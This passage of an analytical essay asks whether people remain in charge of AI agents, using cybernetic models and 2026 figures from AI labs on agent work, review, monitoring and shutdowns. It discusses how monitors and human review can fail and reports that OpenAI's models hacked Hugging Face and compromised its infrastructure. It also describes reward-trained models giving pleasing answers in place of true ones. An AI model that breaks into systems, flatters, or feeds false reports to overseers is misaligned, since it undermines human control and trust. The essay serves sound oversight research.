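The formula gives the temperature at which the greenhouse settles, but Bateson could object that the temperature may never settle. Suppose the machine checks the thermometer once an hour and uses that reading to set its output for the next hour. At G = 1, the temperature goes from 5 to 10, back to 5, and keeps alternating. If the machine is stronger, with G = 2, the swings grow, and the temperature goes from 5 to 15, then to −5, then to 35.

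Engineers learnt to prevent this by slowing the response somewhere in the loop. If each hour the machine makes only a hundredth of the change that the formula gives, the temperature goes from 5 to 10 to 9.95 and stays there, even at G = 100. Bateson's point about delay is still good practical advice. Someone who directs an AI agent that does a week's work between reports will overcorrect if she treats each report as a description of the present.

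The formula also keeps the goal fixed, and the drinker's case shows why that may be unrealistic. Suppose the gardener gets used to the cold and keeps lowering the goal, so that it is always only 1 per cent of the way from the current temperature to 10 degrees. A machine with G = 100 then does no better than one with G = 1 and a fixed goal of 10 degrees, and the greenhouse settles at 7.5 degrees. If she comes to want whatever temperature she has, there is no gap for the machine to act on, and the greenhouse stays at 5 degrees however strong the machine is.

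I think this is a better argument for Bateson's conclusion than the one about the governor. A person can steer a system only to the extent that the system doesn't change her goals. If an AI system persuades her to be satisfied with whatever it produces, she will find nothing to correct. But her goal may also have changed because she learnt something, such as that her plants do fine at 7.5 degrees, and we can't tell which happened from the feedback loop alone.

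### Powers against the Batesonians

William Powers, an American medical physicist, based a theory of behaviour on loops like the one in the greenhouse. In *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), he describes a factory worker who keeps a pressure gauge at 327 pounds per square inch by turning a valve one way at 328 and the other way at 326. But the production manager can phone and change the target, so the manager decides the pressure even though the worker turns the valve.

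Powers, who repaired control systems for the military during the Second World War, also gives the example of a motorised gun. Someone who pushes down on the barrel will think it is stuck, because the motor cancels the push before the barrel visibly moves. The operator can swing the same barrel by turning a knob with two fingers, because the knob sets the position that the motor maintains. So a weak part of a system can be in charge of a much stronger one if it sets the stronger part's goal. This is encouraging for people who direct machines faster or more capable than themselves. However, an instruction in words is much less definite than the position of a knob, and an AI system has to interpret it before acting on it.

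In the 1980s Powers and his colleagues argued with admirers of Bateson in *Continuing the Conversation*, a newsletter on Bateson's ideas that the American Society for Cybernetics later adopted. Judging by Powers's 1987 reply, some contributors found control theory unaesthetic and suspected its supporters of reducing people to machines. He compared their complaints to an obscene phone call and said he was puzzled, because control theory gave a scientific basis to many of their own objections to conventional psychology. Psychologists hoped to control behaviour by manipulating its causes, which Powers thought was futile because people and animals act on goals of their own.

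In a short essay the following year, which doesn't mention Bateson, Powers argued that an organism controls its environment in a way that the environment doesn't control it, even though each affects the other. Organisms use energy from elsewhere to turn small gaps into large actions, whereas an environment normally passes on no more than it receives. Principia Cybernetica's *Powers' Definition of Control* points out that this difference is one of size, so control comes in degrees.

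The side that adapts less is not necessarily in control, even though the title of *You Are Adapting More to Me Than I Am Adapting to You*, which proposes a cybernetic account of power, sounds like a fair description of being in charge. The greenhouse machine constantly adapts to the weather, which never adapts to it, yet the machine controls the temperature.

By "environment", Powers meant passive surroundings such as air and roads. If the loop contains another controller, Bateson's description fits better. Suppose the greenhouse gets a second machine, also with a strength of 100, set to 0 degrees. The temperature settles at (5 + 100 × 10 + 100 × 0) / 201 = 5 degrees, the same as with no machines. In this calculation, each machine changes the temperature by 500 degrees to cancel the other, compared with about 5 for the first machine working alone. Real machines would burn out before reaching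 that output. If the second machine were a hundred times stronger, the temperature would settle at about 0.1 degrees. A person whose AI system has no goals except those she gives it is therefore in the position of the gun's operator. If the system also pursues a conflicting goal, the two work against each other, and it starts to matter that she is weaker.

Powers also gives an example in which it is unclear who controls whom. A parent rewards a child's good behaviour with a spoonful of chocolate syrup and thinks the reward causes the behaviour. Powers argues that the child likes syrup and has discovered how to make the parent produce it. He concludes that anyone who offers rewards is letting someone else use them. This goes too far by his own reasoning, because his equations allow two strong controllers to succeed together if they control different things, as when the parent gets good behaviour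 and the child gets syrup.

The example is still a useful warning about training AI by reward. Offering syrup satisfies an existing taste, while training changes what the model does, but both increase whatever behaviour produces the reward. If people reward answers that please them, they will get pleasing answers, which may not be the true ones they wanted.

### A thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high

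If the greenhouse machine's thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the machine acts on r − (p + 3) instead of r − p. At G = 100, the temperature settles at (100 × 7 + 5) / 101 = 6.98 degrees, while the thermometer reads 9.98. A stronger machine wouldn't correct the error, because it would only bring the greenhouse closer to 7 degrees.

The error has the same effect on the greenhouse as lowering the goal by 3 degrees. Someone who can alter the reading can therefore control the temperature as effectively as someone who can alter the goal. Control depends on both who sets the goal and who supplies the information, and these need not be the same person.

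Powers's theory leads us to expect this, because he held that a control system controls its own sensor signal. In his model of the body, 600 to 800 small loops each control the strain in one tendon. The levels above them act only by setting goals for the loops below, and they receive copies of the readings that those loops use. A person who both acts through an AI system and learns the results from it is in the same position as one of these higher levels.

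Suppose the gardener goes away and leaves an AI agent in charge of the greenhouse, with the faulty thermometer. Every evening the agent emails her that the temperature is 9.98 degrees, so she has no reason to change anything, but the plants are 3 degrees too cold. Nobody has deceived or disobeyed her, and the agent has faithfully pursued the goal she set.

*The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* uses Powers's theory to support the sceptical view that living things construct the world they experience and that knowledge concerns the order they find in that experience. The gardener's experience is orderly, since she gets the same reassuring email every night. But her plants will suffer if the greenhouse is too hot or too cold, even when the email gives a safe temperature, so she has good reason to care whether the email is accurate.

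Bateson advised people to stop thinking of themselves as masters of nature and recognise that they are part of it. Pickering, in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, finds this insufficient because it doesn't tell us what to do once we have changed our minds. The greenhouse example suggests more specific advice, which is to get a reading that doesn't come through the system one is directing. If a neighbour takes his own thermometer into the greenhouse and tells the gardener that it is 6.98 degrees, she can raise the agent's goal to 13. The temperature then settles at 9.95, even though the agent's thermometer is still wrong.

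A temperature is easy to check. Checking would be harder if she had also asked the agent how warm her plants need to be, because the agent would then supply both the reading and the goal. She could still choose whether to take its advice, but the neighbour's thermometer would no longer be enough to show her that something was wrong.

### Ashby's game

Even with accurate information, a person may have too few ways to respond. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, explained this with a game that Strix's *Ashby Ch 11* retells. An opponent picks a row in a table of letters. The player sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

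| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

A player can always get *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and she can get *b* or *c* every time in the same way. But if she loses the use of column γ, she can't get *a* when the opponent picks row 3. With two responses to three disturbances, the best she can do is limit the game to two outcomes. With one response, she has no influence and all three outcomes can occur.

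Ashby called the general rule the *law of requisite variety*, where *variety* is the number of different possibilities. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes can't be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. Each V is a logarithm of the number of possibilities, so division becomes subtraction. K is *buffering*, which reduces variety without any response, as a greenhouse's thick walls do. With eight disturbances, two responses and no buffering, the minimum is 3 − 1 = 2 in binary logarithms, or four outcomes.

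The law of requisite variety is weaker than people often make it sound, so someone who can only approve or reject an AI agent's plans may still be able to direct it, even if it could go wrong in a thousand ways. Principia Cybernetica rejects the common version, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its counterexample is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated world just by tumbling more or less often.

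An off switch is another exception. Suppose we add a fourth column to Ashby's table in which every entry is "stop". The player can now end the game by choosing that column, whichever row the opponent picks. One switch can therefore be enough to put her in charge in the sense that she can stop the system, although she can't use it to get an *a*.

She could also let an AI system choose the columns and tell it only which letter she wants. The system then needs three responses, but she needs only as many instructions as she has goals. This is the same arrangement as the gun and its knob, and it lets people direct a system without matching the variety of its responses.

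The player is also limited by what she knows. Another Principia Cybernetica entry on the law gives a version in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. Suppose the player in the game has all three columns but can't see the table, and an AI system tells her only whether the opponent has picked row 1. If the answer is no, she has to guess between α and γ, and she will sometimes get the wrong letter even though she has every response she needs.

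If the player always believes the system when it names a row, whoever writes its reports can choose the outcome, even though she makes every move and her goal never changes. For example, if the opponent has picked row 2, a report of row 1 makes her choose β, which gives *c*, and a report of row 3 makes her choose γ, which gives *b*. The same is true of the other rows. She would discover the false report as soon as she saw a letter other than *a*, unless she relied on the same system to tell her the result.

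## Whether humans are in charge of AI in practice

Someone who directs AI agents at work often relies on the agents' own reports, much as the player in Ashby's game relied on an AI system. Whether she is in charge depends on which of four things we mean. She may *steer outcomes*, so that what happens is roughly what she wanted. She may have the *authority to decide*, meaning the rules make the decision hers. She may be *able to stop* the agents. Or she may be *answerable*, so that others can demand an explanation and blame her for the result.

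A person can be in charge in one of these senses and not in others. A new minister has authority over her department and is answerable for its mistakes from her first day, but it may be a year before anything it does reflects her wishes. A train passenger can use the emergency cord to stop the train but not to choose where it goes.

Companies that develop AI are a good source of evidence because they give AI agents a great deal of their own work and have begun to publish figures about it.

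### Who decides what the laboratories do

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "people still set our research priorities", and that people also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was stressing that humans remain in charge, but OpenAI's statement is mainly about who has authority. A company can keep formal authority while its staff accept nearly everything the AI agents suggest.

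By OpenAI's own measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This fits the claim that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of decisions. "Drop this idea" takes three words, while the code to test the idea may take thousands of lines. If a researcher asks an agent which of two experiments looks better and follows its advice, she has handed over a decision, but the agent's answer adds very little to the amount of planning text.

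OpenAI reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is a better sign that people were still directing the AI. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They include an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*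 reports that Anthropic worked out the levels from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The word "leads" can also mislead, because at AL4 a person still chooses the task. People could still be making every decision about what to research, even if the 26 per cent figure is right. But the more Claude does from a single instruction, the more small choices it makes that no one checks.

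The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation by METR, an outside non-profit that assesses AI systems and their risks. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, but METR saw signs that the models' fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

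This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That motive is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

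METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning sign. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR can publish its disagreement but can't decide what Anthropic does next. The "people" who set priorities at these companies are their own staff and managers. OpenAI itself says that the most capable AI must be democratically governed, and authority inside a company isn't democratic governance.

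### How much the overseers see

People with authority over AI agents have little influence over outcomes if they can't keep up with what the agents produce. Software is the best-documented case. Programmers usually submit changes as a *pull request*, which lets a colleague check them before they become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they reached that target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

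Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat.

The flat rates are good news for the company, but they could have several explanations. The AI-written code may have been as good as the developers' own, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Fewer people may also have understood the code well enough to notice its faults, and developers only undo a change after someone has found a fault in it. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, because developers could use as much of it as they wanted and chose when to start.

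Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors produced it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the paper's methods could detect any AI use, so agents can't fully explain why it is so low.

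*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Both findings can hold if reviewers skip a lot of AI-written code but go through more rounds on the code they do review.

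All of this measures whether people check an AI's output, but people can check it and still miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

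Having a person review an AI system's output can make the results worse, even if she catches many of the errors. Suppose a system grades 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. If the most experienced radiologists reviewed them and performed as they did in the experiment, they would correct about 46 of the 100 errors. But they would also change about 160 of the 900 correct grades to wrong ones, leaving about 215 errors instead of 100. Some of these errors would be harmless, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same treatment.

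At Anthropic, software does most of the checking. About 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and Mint reports that a second monitoring system, which examines their work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these reach a person. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see about one in every one or two million. Those 50 may be the right ones for people to read. Airport staff also open only some bags, and they can search more of the suspicious ones because a scanner has cleared the rest. The airport can test its scanner by sending through a bag with a fake weapon in it. Anthropic's staff need similar tests, or samples that the monitor didn't choose, because a controller may not notice when the reading she acts on is wrong.

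### What stopping has involved

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI presumably had the power to stop the models, but people can use that power only when they know that a model is doing something they should stop.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This is good evidence that a leading company can interrupt its own work, even when doing so sets it back considerably.

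OpenAI's data also show how limited the effect of a stop can be. On 7 August the company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, to more secure facilities. In the following week, the computing power used to train models of that class with reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 per cent. But computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI itself notes this shift, and says people will naturally find other uses for computers that a new rule has left idle. The restriction served its purpose, since the risk came from Astra in particular, but it would have been almost useless as a way to slow AI research as a whole.

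Software also stops individual actions. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic said publicly that a monitor checks every action by its research agents beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked more than 21,000. This shows that the monitor can intervene, but we would also need to know how many harmful actions it let through.

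Each company can stop its own agents, but no mechanism exists for stopping the whole industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Anthropic proposed a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown and for government regulation. Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Each company therefore still has a reason not to stop for long while its rivals carry on.

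### When institutions no longer need people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in general could lose influence even if each person were in charge of their own AI agents. Institutions, it argues, serve people partly because people have formal powers over them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. A government that wants to rob its citizens needs officials and soldiers to do it, and it depends on taxes from people who could strike or leave. A company that treats its staff badly has trouble hiring more.

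If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it and may lose to competitors if it doesn't. Institutions then need less human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence can reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence law, and a state that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, as when a manager replaces her staff with agents that do exactly what she asks.

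Critics reply that influence doesn't always depend on being useful. Most pensioners don't work, yet governments take care not to offend them because they vote. People also own property and have legal rights that don't lapse when they lose their jobs. And if AI systems do what their users want, ordinary people can use them too. Only landlords' associations can now afford to have every proposed housing law reviewed, but a tenant could have an AI agent read them all and tell her which ones would hurt her.

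The example of pensioners is weaker than it looks, because they live in states that still need the work of their children and grandchildren. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Several of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive losing one source of popular influence. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets, so its case doesn't show what would happen if a government needed nobody's work.

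The tenant's agent helps her only if it is about as good as the landlords' agents and she can tell whether it is working for her or for the company that supplies it. The critics are right that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but their argument depends on arrangements for access and ownership that somebody would have to make while people still had the influence to insist on them.

The evidence from software doesn't yet fit the argument well. AI made reviewers more of a bottleneck at He and colleagues' company, and The Next Web reports the same of Anthropic. Reviewers have bargaining power for as long as they are a bottleneck. But He and colleagues' company responded by automating the reviewing, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect an institution to do.

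### Who answers for the result

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to assess claims for disability benefit. The system misreads a form and recommends rejecting a claim from a man who is entitled to the money. A clerk who reviews 200 recommendations a day approves the rejection after about two minutes, and the man loses his flat.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that cases like this may leave nobody to blame. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and influenced it. Designers can meet those conditions when a machine follows rules they wrote. But a machine that learns from examples forms its own rules, so even careful designers may be unable to predict a particular mistake. The clerk didn't know about the mistake, the council bought a product that had passed its tests, and nobody can meaningfully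 punish the software.

The gap is probably narrower than Matthias thought. The law can make people pay without finding them at fault. Someone in England who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. The designers could also foresee that the system would make some mistakes, even if they couldn't foresee this one, and they decided how many were acceptable. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a healthy tree falls on a car in a storm.

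The man may want more than blame and compensation. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps: there may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain their own conduct to each other, officials may be unable to account for their decisions to the public, and engineers may not feel any duty to prevent harm. Compensation from the council would not close the last three gaps.

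The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that people would fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude put the plane into a stall. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automation had helped make those mistakes likely. The council could similarly blame and dismiss the clerk while keeping the system.

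Both worries suggest that a person should have real control before we make her answerable. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out what that would take in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars. They give two conditions:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
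2. *Tracing*: we can trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

The benefits system fails the tracking condition in this man's case because the council uses it to pay people who are entitled, but the decision followed from a misread form. The clerk doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, since she doesn't know how often the system misreads forms. A manager who had studied its errors and chosen to accept them might satisfy that condition without seeing any claims. A person's approval of every action is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

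The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. If the council cared mainly about saving money, a system that rejected doubtful claims would track the council's reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only relevant *moral* reasons count, but then people need to agree on what those are before they can say whether a system is under control.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are running. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before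 anyone acts on it.

Decisions about public benefits are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the man in our example couldn't yet rely on Article 14. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, until an amending law postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Software development isn't on the list, so the Article wouldn't apply to a typical coding agent even then.

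The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies could make matters worse by making flawed systems look acceptable and shifting blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Article 14 is better than a rule that only requires a human signature, because it specifies what the overseer must be able to do. But telling radiologists about automation bias might not have stopped many of them from following the wrong suggestions, and a stop button doesn't give the clerk more than two minutes. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that oversight of a particular system would work.

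### Whether relational accounts let firms off

If intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, or to a whole network of people and machines, a company might blame a mistake on the network. The council could blame the developer, the developer could blame the data, and both could point out that the clerk had approved the decision. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. A critic of relational accounts can say that they make this shifting of blame philosophically respectable.

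Defenders reply that these accounts draw attention to more people. An investigator who treats the software as the decision-maker will ask what was wrong with it, while one who treats the whole office as the decision-maker will also ask who set the clerk's quota, who chose the form, and who had seen the error rate. Elish's work on crumple zones depends on looking at the whole system this way.

Companies can also try to escape blame by treating the machine as a separate individual. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took it to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. In 2024 the tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.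 It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

So neither way of talking inherently favours companies. As with the restaurant and its wine glass, who has a property is a separate question from who must answer for its effects. People can combine a distributed account of thinking with a definite rule about blame. Hutchins held that the whole navigation team worked out the *Palau*'s position, yet US Navy regulations make a ship's commanding officer fully responsible for the ship.

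The critics have a point that sharing responsibility among everybody can leave nobody in particular responsible. If a hundred people each contributed a little to the man's losing his flat, each can decide that their share is too small to act on. The philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a partial answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argues that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a duty to help change it, in addition to the liability of those who did something wrong. This shared duty concerns the future, so a firm can't use it to excuse what it has already done. In practice, somebody has to settle in advance who will answer for a system, while the relational account helps identify what else needs to change.

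### Institutions for groups of agents

Most of these rules assume one system with identifiable users. Evans and colleagues, who argue that intelligence is plural and social, expect billions of agents that can copy themselves and hand out tasks to each other. Today, the usual way to make AI behave well is for people to reward good answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and say that it can't scale to so many agents. They instead propose *institutional alignment*, which would give agents roles with fixed duties and limits. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. With similar roles for agents, we would need to know less about each agent's character.

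They also want AI systems to check each other, as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments that a ministry's AI produces. As an example of regulating without such systems, they describe a financial regulator that sends business graduates with spreadsheets to catch traders who use AI to collude.

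*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar prediction, that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of them general, that together can do what no single one can. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do. The paper proposes that agents should deal with each other inside controlled markets that are partly separated from the outside economy. Agents would have reputations to lose, people could audit records of their transactions, and the market would have ways to stop problems before they spread.

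Both proposals address a weakness in overseeing AI systems individually. But a controlled market protects the outside world only if the models inside it cannot get out, and OpenAI's models have already broken into another company's systems.

For AI systems to check each other, they also need to fail in different ways. If a company's hiring algorithm and the labour department's AI auditor ran on the same language model, they would tend to overlook the same things. The risk of prison and disgrace also helps deter human judges from taking bribes, but it isn't clear what would deter an AI agent that someone can delete and restart. Evans and colleagues could answer that the people who run the agent can still go to prison, but then the institution depends on tracing the agent's conduct to them.

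By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a government that fills its offices with AI auditors also loses some of the people who might have refused an unjust order, because it needs fewer human officials. Evans and colleagues insist that humans remain in the loop and that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They describe humans and agents in many roles but don't say which ones people must keep. A human judge who could overturn an auditor's findings would have authority over it, but if she had 200 findings to review each day and knew only what the auditor had told her, she would be no better placed than the clerk.
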